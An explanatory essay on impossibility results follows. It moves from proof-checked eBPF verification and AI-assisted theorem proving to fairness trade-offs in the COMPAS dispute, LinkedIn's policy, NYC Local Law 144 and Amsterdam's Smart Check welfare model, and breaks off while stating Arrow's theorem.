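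In any proof system for general programs, some programs that never crash have no proof of this, so a kernel that requires proofs will reject them. If every such program had a proof, one could determine whether any given program crashes by running it while checking all possible proofs in order of length, until it crashed or a proof turned up. That is impossible because the question is undecidable.

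In November 2025, Sun proposed such a system for Linux in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it sends the exact condition it could not establish to an ordinary program outside the kernel. That program looks for a proof using a solver with more than 500,000 lines of code. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, because the kernel's own checker, about 5,000 lines long, examines the result. The checker can check an eight-megabyte proof in three seconds.

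The proof for the 800-byte buffer has 33 steps. Twenty deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers and establish that the second record starts at byte n. Others simplify n + (800 − n) to 800. The last few derive a contradiction from the assumption that the record runs past byte 800.

With this addition, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Many of the 512 came from the same source code compiled with different settings, and Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF, said that lots of the failures were similar. The result is therefore impressive for those patterns but only a rough guide to how many other programs the addition would help.

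The arrangement's security depends on the checker, in which Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. The checker accepted some steps without checking them, and they showed that an attacker could forge a proof and load an unsafe program. Their replacement, Keel, is 1.3 times faster and comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. It still relies on the verifier to specify the right condition and on the C compiler to translate Keel correctly.

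### What proofs about software cost

People have proved much larger programs correct, but with great effort. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools that other projects could reuse. By the same date, Xavier Leroy's team had spent roughly three person-years on CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs faithfully. Such work can improve speed as well as safety. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) report in *Software is Infrastructure* that CompCert let Airbus reduce the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

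AI models suit this work because a proof assistant rejects their mistakes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" for a strict checker. Progress in 2026 was quick. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) presented a theorem from seL4 that models failed to prove when asked directly, even after several rounds of proof assistant feedback. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex outperformed systems built specifically to write proofs.

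Proving seL4 with an AI agent would still be expensive. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that seL4 has 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals. One recent agent cost an average of $12.60 per benchmark problem, so at that rate seL4 would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees. Eleven person-years at $150,000 each would cost $1.65 million, so on this estimate the agent would save little money, though many agents working in parallel could save years. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate assumes that the agent would solve every goal and that seL4's goals are as hard as the benchmark problems. The paper aimed to make such agents cheaper, and a lower cost per goal would increase the savings.

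Neither figure covers the work of deciding what to prove. A checker can confirm a proof that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, but people still have to review the specification. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct.

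## Why three measures of fairness conflict, and by how much

Deciding what to prove is also the hard part when a program has to treat two groups fairly. In 2016, a software company and a team of journalists judged the same risk score by different measures and reached opposite conclusions about whether it was fair. Within months, researchers proved that the measures conflict, except in a few special cases, whenever the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in the other.

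### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a news organization, obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years. In May 2016 it reported that the tool was biased against black defendants.

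ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will reoffend. It reports that the tool flagged 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. The tool gave low scores to 28% of the black defendants who did reoffend, compared with 48% of the white defendants who did.

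In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. It compared how often flagged black and white defendants went on to reoffend. By that measure the tool treated the races about equally. ProPublica's own figures also show this, with 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffending.

Both sets of figures could be right because they measure different things. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and that likelihood was much the same for black and white defendants. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, which was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Someone ProPublica quoted in its reply to Northpointe drew the same contrast, between "the perspective of the sentencer" and that of the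 defendant.

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of neglecting the base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denies the accusation. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, the reporters still found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

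Those base rates are probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. Correcting this lowers the overall base rate from 45% to about 36%. The correction matters less for the disputed error rates, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not.

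### One equation behind both sets of figures

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation connects the two sides' measures. It has four terms:

- p, the base rate
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of people who do reoffend whom the tool fails to flag
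- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who do reoffend

ProPublica compared the two error rates, and Northpointe compared the PPV.

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people the tool flags wrongly, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

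FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of reoffending, which changing the tool's cutoff or formula does not affect. In ProPublica's data, the odds were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Multiplying by the other two factors gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 45% and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23%, the two rates ProPublica reported.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of all its flags, so it also flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group the base rate is 30%, so the tool correctly flags 210 people and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 12.9%. When PPV and FNR are equal across groups, the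 ratio of the false positive rates equals the ratio of the odds of reoffending, here 2.3 to 1, so a more accurate tool doesn't change it.

This conflict arises in every population where the base rates differ, unless all of the tool's flags are correct or all of them are wrong, whereas Rice's theorem is only a worst-case claim. ProPublica's later article *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that the disparity arises inevitably from the test's design. Some disparity is inevitable if the PPV is to be equal, but not necessarily one this large. If COMPAS had the same PPV and FNR for both races, at the levels ProPublica found for all defendants together (61% and 37%), the false positive rates would have been 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points instead of the actual 21.

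Chouldechova calculated that if the PPV for black defendants had to match that for white defendants, equalizing the false positive rates would require raising the FNR for black defendants from 28% to around 70%. The tool would then miss most of the black defendants who reoffend. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

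The gap in false positive rates matters most when a high score brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives the maximum sentence to people with high scores and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the average sentences of black and white defendants is then that gap multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If those sentences were ten months and zero, COMPAS's 21-point gap would mean that black defendants who would not reoffend served about two months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

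### The same conflict without a cutoff

The conflict remains even if a tool reports only the score and applies no cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They treat a score as a probability and set three conditions. Calibration within groups requires that, of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. One balance condition requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The other requires the same for people who don't have the outcome. All three conditions can hold only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

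The proof starts from calibration, which makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p. Let y be the average score of the people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who do not. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. But if the base rates differ, so do the odds p/(1 − p), and the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who has the outcome must then score 1, and everyone else must score 0.

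The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a judge's or a doctor's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect estimate of who is a carrier must be skewed for at least one sex, give non-carriers of one sex a higher average risk than non-carriers of the other, or give carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other.

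### What a tolerance of five points allows

Both theorems require exact equality, which few people would insist on. Suppose a regulator accepts differences of up to five percentage points in each measure. In the table below, the group with the 50% base rate keeps its PPV of 70% and its FNR of 30%. The last two rows use the full allowance for the other group, lowering its PPV to 65% and its FNR to 25%.

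| Base rate | PPV | FNR | Correct flags per 1,000 people | Wrong flags | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 350 | 150 | 30.0% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% | 210 | 90 | 12.9% |
| 40% | 65% | 25% | 300 | 162 | 26.9% |
| 30% | 65% | 25% | 225 | 121 | 17.3% |

With base rates of 50% and 40%, the false positive rates are 30% and 26.9%, so the two groups are within five points of each other on all three measures. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the same five-point differences in the other two measures leave the false positive rates almost 13 points apart.

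However, a 20-point difference in base rates does not always push the false positive rates too far apart. If the PPV is 90% and the FNR is 30% in both groups, the false positive rates are 7.8% and 3.3%, which is close enough without further adjustment. A poor tool's rates can also be close enough if it flags few people. With a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 80%, they are 8.6% and 3.7%.

In both of these cases, people in one group are still 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap in percentage points is small only because wrong flags are rare. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case, in which the rates of wrong flags are 0.2% and 4%. This passes a five-point test, but among 10,000 people in each group who don't have the outcome, the tool would wrongly flag 20 in one group and 400 in the other. It is hard to call that approximately fair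 if a flag means a night in jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, but it excludes little when each condition has to hold only to within 5% of the value it compares. At that tolerance, their formula excludes only cases where the base rates differ by more than about 32 points and, in at least one group, the people who have the outcome score below about 0.68 on average. At 1%, those limits tighten to about 10 points and 0.9. The theorem doesn't show that a fair score exists in the remaining cases, so researchers have had to look for one.

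### Looking for models that come close

Bell and colleagues made the most systematic search, first counting the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that satisfy Chouldechova's equation for two groups, with each value rounded to a whole percentage. Raising the tolerance from zero to ten points increased the total from 3,640 to 199,314. At five points, many combinations still existed when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%.

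They then used five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh, and a US census survey. These gave 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race. For each pairing, they tested whether a list of people, such as students to receive extra tutoring, could be chosen to meet all three fairness conditions. Because of the problem with small rates, they compared groups by ratio, requiring each group's FPR, FNR and PPV to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They also capped the PPV at 70% so that the lists contained a realistic number of mistakes.

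Suitable lists existed at some lengths for 29 of the 32 pairings, and at every length tried for 15 of those. One of the three pairings with no suitable list was the Ukrainian German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones.

This is good evidence that it is mathematically possible to come close to satisfying all three measures at once, but much weaker evidence that anyone can build a model that does so. Bell and colleagues trained no models. Instead, an optimizer picked the lists using the true outcomes, which no real school or bank has when it makes its decisions. They acknowledge that how to find such a model is still an open question.

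Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. In the diabetes data, lists covering 5 to 10% of the patients passed even though the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men. A short list misses nearly everyone who has the outcome, so the FNR is close to 100% in every group and the ratio is close to 1. If a list found 10% of the sick people in one group and 2% in the other, the FNRs would be 90% and 98%. The list would pass the ratio test, although a sick person in the first group would be five times as likely to get help. Using ratios prevents people from exploiting small false positive rates, but they can still exploit large false negative rates in a similar way.

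*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022), written by a team mostly from LinkedIn, describes a method for adjusting an existing model's scores. The method sorts the scores into bins and sets, for each group, the probability of moving a person from one bin to another. It looks for the smallest changes that keep three fairness measures within chosen tolerances. Two of these are equalized odds, which requires people with the same outcome to have the same spread of scores in both groups, and predictive rate parity, which requires people in the same bin to be equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to.

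The remaining measure, demographic parity, requires the two groups as a whole to have the same distribution of scores. This conflicts with accuracy when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon proved that if a tool flags the same share of both groups, its overall error rates for the two groups add up to at least the difference in base rates. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the error rates add up to at least 20%.

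Hsu and colleagues report that their method improved all three measures at once with little loss of performance. The effect of a tolerance depends on the number of bins. With ten equal bins, each holds about a tenth of a group, so a five-point tolerance for demographic parity would allow 12.5% of one group into the top bin and 7.5% of the other. Hsu and colleagues say they built the method because the impossibility theorem had led most researchers to work on only one or two measures. By the tests used for Astrée, this is direct evidence that the theorem influenced a design, though the design is a research method and not a change to LinkedIn's products.

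People often cite Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani's 2021 study of public-policy models in the same debate, but it tested an easier problem. As Bell and colleagues describe it, the team found models for four policy problems that equalized false negative rates between groups without lowering the PPV. The equation allows this because the false positive rates were free to differ. The result is still encouraging for an agency that cares most about not overlooking people who need help. Rodolfa and colleagues suspected that equalizing the rates had so little effect on PPV because such programs can serve only a limited number of people, so only the top of the ranking matters.

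Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue for keeping all the conflicting measures and stating how much difference is acceptable in each. They see each measure as expressing some people's idea of fairness, so dropping one would leave those people out. They also argue that training a model on conflicting goals makes it more reliable on new data. Their evidence for this includes models that label the objects in an image while estimating depth, a task quite different from making a model fair between groups. The case for stated tolerances doesn't depend on this second argument, but each tolerance has to suit the rate it applies to. A five-point limit is strict for a PPV of 70% but almost meaningless for a false positive rate of 1%.

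### Whether fairness requires these measures at all

The philosopher Brian Hedden made a more radical argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. It uses all the relevant information and ignores which room a person is in, so it seems perfectly fair.

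Two groups can have equal base rates and still differ on all three measures. In room A, 50 people have coins with an 80% chance of heads and 50 have coins with a 20% chance. In room B, the chances are 60% and 40%. On average, half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. In each room, the program predicts heads for the 50 people whose coins have the higher chance. In room A, 10 of those coins land tails on average, out of 50 tails in the room, so the false positive rate is 20%. In room B, it is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The false negative rates are also 20% and 40%, and the PPVs are 80% and 60%.

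If the program is fair, fairness cannot require any of these measures to be equal. Hedden concluded that fairness does not require most of the measures in the literature, and that calibration within groups is the only one the example does not rule out, since coins labeled 80% land heads 80% of the time in either room. On this view, the theorems do not show that fairness is impossible, because they combine calibration with conditions that fairness does not require.

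Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that the example leaves out what makes risk scores troubling. The label on a coin describes that coin, but a risk score predicts what one person will do from what similar people did. A defendant can therefore get a high score largely because of other people's behavior. The paper argues that such predictions may have to meet further conditions to be fair.

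Real scores also lack reliable labels. COMPAS's record consists of arrests, and Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch reoffenders of one race more often than those of another, a score can match the arrest figures exactly and still exaggerate the first group's risk of reoffending. Calibration to arrests, the measure COMPAS came closest to meeting, would then not prove that the score was fair.

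## What fairness auditors, companies and lawmakers did about the conflict

A team that builds a risk score for groups with different base rates cannot equalize every fairness measure, so it has to decide which differences to accept. Since 2018, software makers have published guides to making that decision, and a few companies and cities have published the choices they made. Some of the relevant law is much older than the proofs.

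### Toolkits for choosing a measure

Aequitas is a free program that checks a model's predictions for differences between groups. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, report that data scientists and policymakers who tried it before release both complained that it offered many measures but no help in connecting them to a real problem. They then worked with policymakers on a "fairness tree", a chart of questions that leads to a measure. One question is whether a flag will help people or hurt them. The user should compare wrong flags across groups if a flag leads to a fine, but compare how often the model misses people who need help if it leads to housing assistance. Saleiro and colleagues cite both of the 2016 proofs, but they say they made the tree because users were confused, so the theorem was at most part of the cause.

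The choice remains hard, as one of their own audits shows. A US city wanted to offer help to 150 people, out of about 400,000 with repeated contact with the criminal justice system. Of the 150 people the model picked, 73% later reoffended, compared with 43% under the city's existing method. Since 150 places could reach almost none of the people who would reoffend, the auditors set aside the false negative rate. Instead, they compared reoffending among the people the model passed over, which was 5.6% for black people and 3.5% for white people. The ratio of 1.6 is well outside their example tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25.

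But no list of 150 people could have passed. The audit's figures imply that the data covered about 90,000 black people, so filling all 150 places with black people who would reoffend would have lowered the 5.6% by less than 0.2 points. The measure mostly reproduced the groups' base rates and depended very little on the model.

IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, has 77 fairness measures. O'Reilly's *Understanding and Measuring Bias with AIF 360* advises using several, chosen with the help of experts and the people affected within the organization. According to *AI Fairness 360*, a summary of the toolkit's guidance, the choice depends partly on one's "worldview", meaning whether one believes that the groups are really equal and the data distort this, or that the data can be taken at face value. The AI Verify Foundation's *use fairness tree* adapts the Aequitas chart for its own users, and *Statistical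 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists three more sets of diagrams or rules of thumb for choosing a measure.

Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, has the frankest documentation about the conflict. Its page *Fairness in Machine Learning* explains that the conflict comes from different understandings of fairness, that mathematics cannot resolve it, and that sometimes no measure is suitable. *Common fairness metrics* describes three criteria: equal selection rates, equal false positive and false negative rates, and equal true positive rates alone. It leaves out PPV, so a user who relied on these three could check ProPublica's claim about COMPAS but not Northpointe's.

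### What practitioners do with the toolkits

Few practitioners seem to weigh one measure against another. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports on eleven people who used Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 on data about school students. Most copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of measure would imply. Five of the seven participants who had planned to predict a number switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. In a survey for the same paper, only 5 of 31 respondents said their organization had a defined process for fairness. Respondents volunteered, so the true share may well be lower.

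The interviews in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) suggest that many teams don't measure fairness, or treat accuracy as a substitute for it. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024) found that practitioners' intention to use a fairness toolkit depended mainly on whether they expected it to reduce bias, and also on habit.

People outside the field choose different fairness measures than AI experts do. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Many used two to four measures in all, choosing different ones for different characteristics. AI experts more often pick equal selection rates, which are easier to calculate and common in legal settings.

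### LinkedIn's stated choice

LinkedIn is unusual in having published both its choice of fairness measure and its reasons. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites the impossibility proofs and sets a default that depends on whether an AI system allocates something scarce. If it does, as with places in a recruiter's search results, a given score should mean the same for every group, which is close to Northpointe's position. If it doesn't, as when a member browses job recommendations, the system should work well enough for each group.

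LinkedIn set a default partly because engineers rarely know enough about a product's social context to make the trade-off themselves. It also wanted to keep equal treatment by the AI separate from efforts to make outcomes more equal. It pursues more equal outcomes through the product, for example by telling recruiters when women are underrepresented in a search. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that their default may preserve existing inequalities, and call this a "conscious choice".

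The team applied the policy to a feature that suggests profiles to look at. Women with a given score formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was scoring women too low. The gap was 13.3%, and the team's best attempt to close it without using gender only reduced it to 10.7%. Adjusting the scores by gender closed it in offline tests. In a live trial, the adjustment narrowed the gap and raised the number of actions people took on the suggested profiles by 2%. The team also checked whether greater visibility had brought women more unwanted contact. Women accepted 23% of connection requests, up from 20%, and reported slightly fewer of them.

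LinkedIn changed its design because it had measured a gap. The theorem's influence shows instead in the policy, which changed what LinkedIn claimed by stating a choice that most companies leave unstated.

A year before LinkedIn's policy appeared, Hsu and colleagues suspected that the theorem had encouraged practitioners to test only one measure, which they called an "undesirable practice". Two of them, Hsu and Basu, then helped write the policy, which comes close to this practice. LinkedIn gave other reasons for its default, so it would be too harsh to say it used the theorem as an excuse. The teams in the interview studies that measured nothing did not need the theorem to justify this. But the proofs only prevent a company from equalizing all the measures, and it can still calculate and publish them. In LinkedIn's case, the error rates for men and women before and after the adjustment would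 have shown its effect by ProPublica's standard.

By June 2026 LinkedIn was also testing for differences by race. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, explain that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have volunteered their race, so the company estimates probabilities from surnames and locations. Encryption keeps the team that holds the estimates from seeing the product data, and the product team from seeing the estimates. One test checks whether candidates from one group prove more relevant than the people ranked just above them, another compares how useful each group finds its recommendations, and neither compares error rates. Osoba and colleagues applied one test to each of two systems and found no statistically significant bias. The pass mark is lenient, however, because a system passes if the groups' confidence intervals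 overlap, and those intervals are wider when there is less data.

### Laws that use one measure

US employment law has had a numerical test since 1978, when federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is almost 40 years older than the impossibility proofs, but they apply to it. If the tool in the earlier example, with a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in both groups, were used to choose people for job interviews, it would select 50% of the group with the 50% base rate and 30% of the group with the 30% base rate. The ratio is 0.6, so the tool would fail the four-fifths rule even though its PPV and FNR are the same for both groups.

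The law handles this better than the arithmetic suggests, because an employer that fails the 80% test can still defend its selection procedure by showing that it is related to the job, often with evidence that it predicts performance. Both selection rates and predictive accuracy can therefore affect the outcome of a case. People who use the 80% figure as a general test of fairness usually leave out this defense. Fairlearn considers the rule invalid outside US federal employment law.

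New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, by sex and by race or ethnicity, and divides it by the highest group's rate. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum and doesn't require anyone to check whether the people selected did the job well. The rules don't mention that these ratios can conflict with other measures of fairness.

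The law demands little, and poor compliance has further limited its effect on hiring. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

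Neither EU nor US federal law specifies which error rates developers should equalize. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and public benefits, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it doesn't specify a measure of bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Older EU law prohibits neutral-looking practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever uses them can justify them. It sets no fixed numerical threshold for that disadvantage. In the US, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone, but workers can still bring such cases themselves under the Civil Rights Act.

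The courts that used COMPAS changed little. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could keep consulting the scores at sentencing, though not as the deciding factor. It also required written warnings, including one that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The warnings changed the claims made about the tool but not its design. ProPublica's reporting, which the court knew about, is a more likely cause than the theorems, which appeared later that year. Chouldechova's suggestion of a different cutoff for each group would have changed the design, but a US court would probably reject separate cutoffs for black and white defendants as racial discrimination.

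### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stated which fairness measure it had chosen and then tested the resulting model on real applicants. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The Dutch public had also just learned that a national algorithm had helped officials wrongly accuse thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped for fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and savings of €2.4 million a year.

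The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how much each fact adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version:

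| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The measures conflict because the two groups' base rates differ, as they did with COMPAS. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others had something worth investigating.

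The city chose the measure in the second row, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the measure in the last row but rejected it as too concerned with efficiency. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city also ran this check on its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

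The data scientists tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. This weakened any link the model had learned between the facts it used and a non-Western background. On the test data, the gap by nationality almost vanished. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

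A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables from the model, including age. In March 2022 they asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with a live pilot in mid-2023. Its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, claimed that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost every sensitive characteristic.

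The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, stopped the pilot. By its own rough estimate, the city had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own check had found them biased against the same groups as the model in the pilot.

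### Why the bias came back

The impossibility theorem does not explain this failure. The city was trying to equalize only one measure, which no theorem rules out, and in the pilot the model failed on that same measure. Hsu's team also showed that a model that is far from equal on several measures can sometimes improve on all of them, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias by one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it by another.

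The city's measure is also easier to combine with other measures than those in the COMPAS dispute are. Suppose the model flagged 30% of Dutch and 30% of non-Dutch applicants, and a third of the flags in each group were wrong. Then 10% of each group would be wrongly flagged, and the groups would be equal on the measures in the first, second and fourth rows of the table despite their different base rates. Only the false positive rates (19% and 25%) and the false negative rates (57% and 67%) would differ. The theorem doesn't explain the pilot, though it explains why the city had to choose and may explain some of the side effects of reweighting.

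The training data better explain the model's poor accuracy. More than half of the past investigations had been labeled as justified, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on people already under suspicion will tend to flag too many ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the cutoff to flag fewer people, but this would not necessarily have removed the new bias. The labels also depended partly on each investigator's judgment. The reweighting was tuned to old cases, so it may have overcorrected once the mix of applicants changed.

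Chance could also have contributed to the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 146 wrongly flagged women and 120 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model had no bias, a gap at least that large would appear in about one in 13 pilots. The actual numbers may have been more or less conclusive, but a city that checks several groups in a sample this size should expect some false alarms. Paul de Koning, who ran the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped show whether the model was biased.

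### Changing the decision instead of the score

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green argued that debates like Amsterdam's start too late. The proofs concern a single decision about people whose circumstances already differ, and they take the consequences of that decision as given. Green proposed asking why the groups' base rates differ and whether the decision worsens the underlying inequality. If it does, he argued, a government should reduce the inequality or change what happens to people with high scores. For pretrial risk scores, it could limit detention and offer defendants support.

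The proofs still hold when a high score has milder consequences, but the conflict does less harm. If a high score added a week to a sentence instead of ten months, COMPAS's gap in false positive rates would add an average of about a day and a half, instead of two months, to the sentences of black defendants who would not reoffend. If a high score leads only to an offer of help, a wrong flag wastes some money but harms hardly anyone, so there is little reason to insist on equal false positive rates. Without that requirement, the other two measures no longer conflict.

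This works less well when what is being allocated is scarce. An employer with one job has to reject all but one applicant, however it scores them and whatever it offers those it rejects. It also requires decisions that a developer has no power to make, since only lawmakers and courts can limit detention. LinkedIn's prompts to recruiters are a modest version of the same idea that a company can carry out alone.

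Amsterdam did have the power to change the decision. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city and opposed Smart Check, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, and it might miss more people in one group than in another. But the people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

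## Arrow's theorem in elections, matching markets and product design

Amsterdam's officials and its council of benefit recipients disagreed about Smart Check, and the officials prevailed because they had the power to decide. A group with nobody in charge needs a rule for combining its members' preferences, and Arrow's theorem limits what any such rule can do. The theorem applies to rankings from any source, including voters, engineers comparing designs, and the tests on a leaderboard of AI models.

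### What Arrow proved

Suppose one voter prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting on each pair therefore produces a cycle, and whichever option wins, two voters would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785.

Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. With three or more options and at least two voters, he proved that no rule meets all of these conditions:

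- The rule accepts any set of rankings and always returns a group ranking without cycles.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B (unanimity).
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

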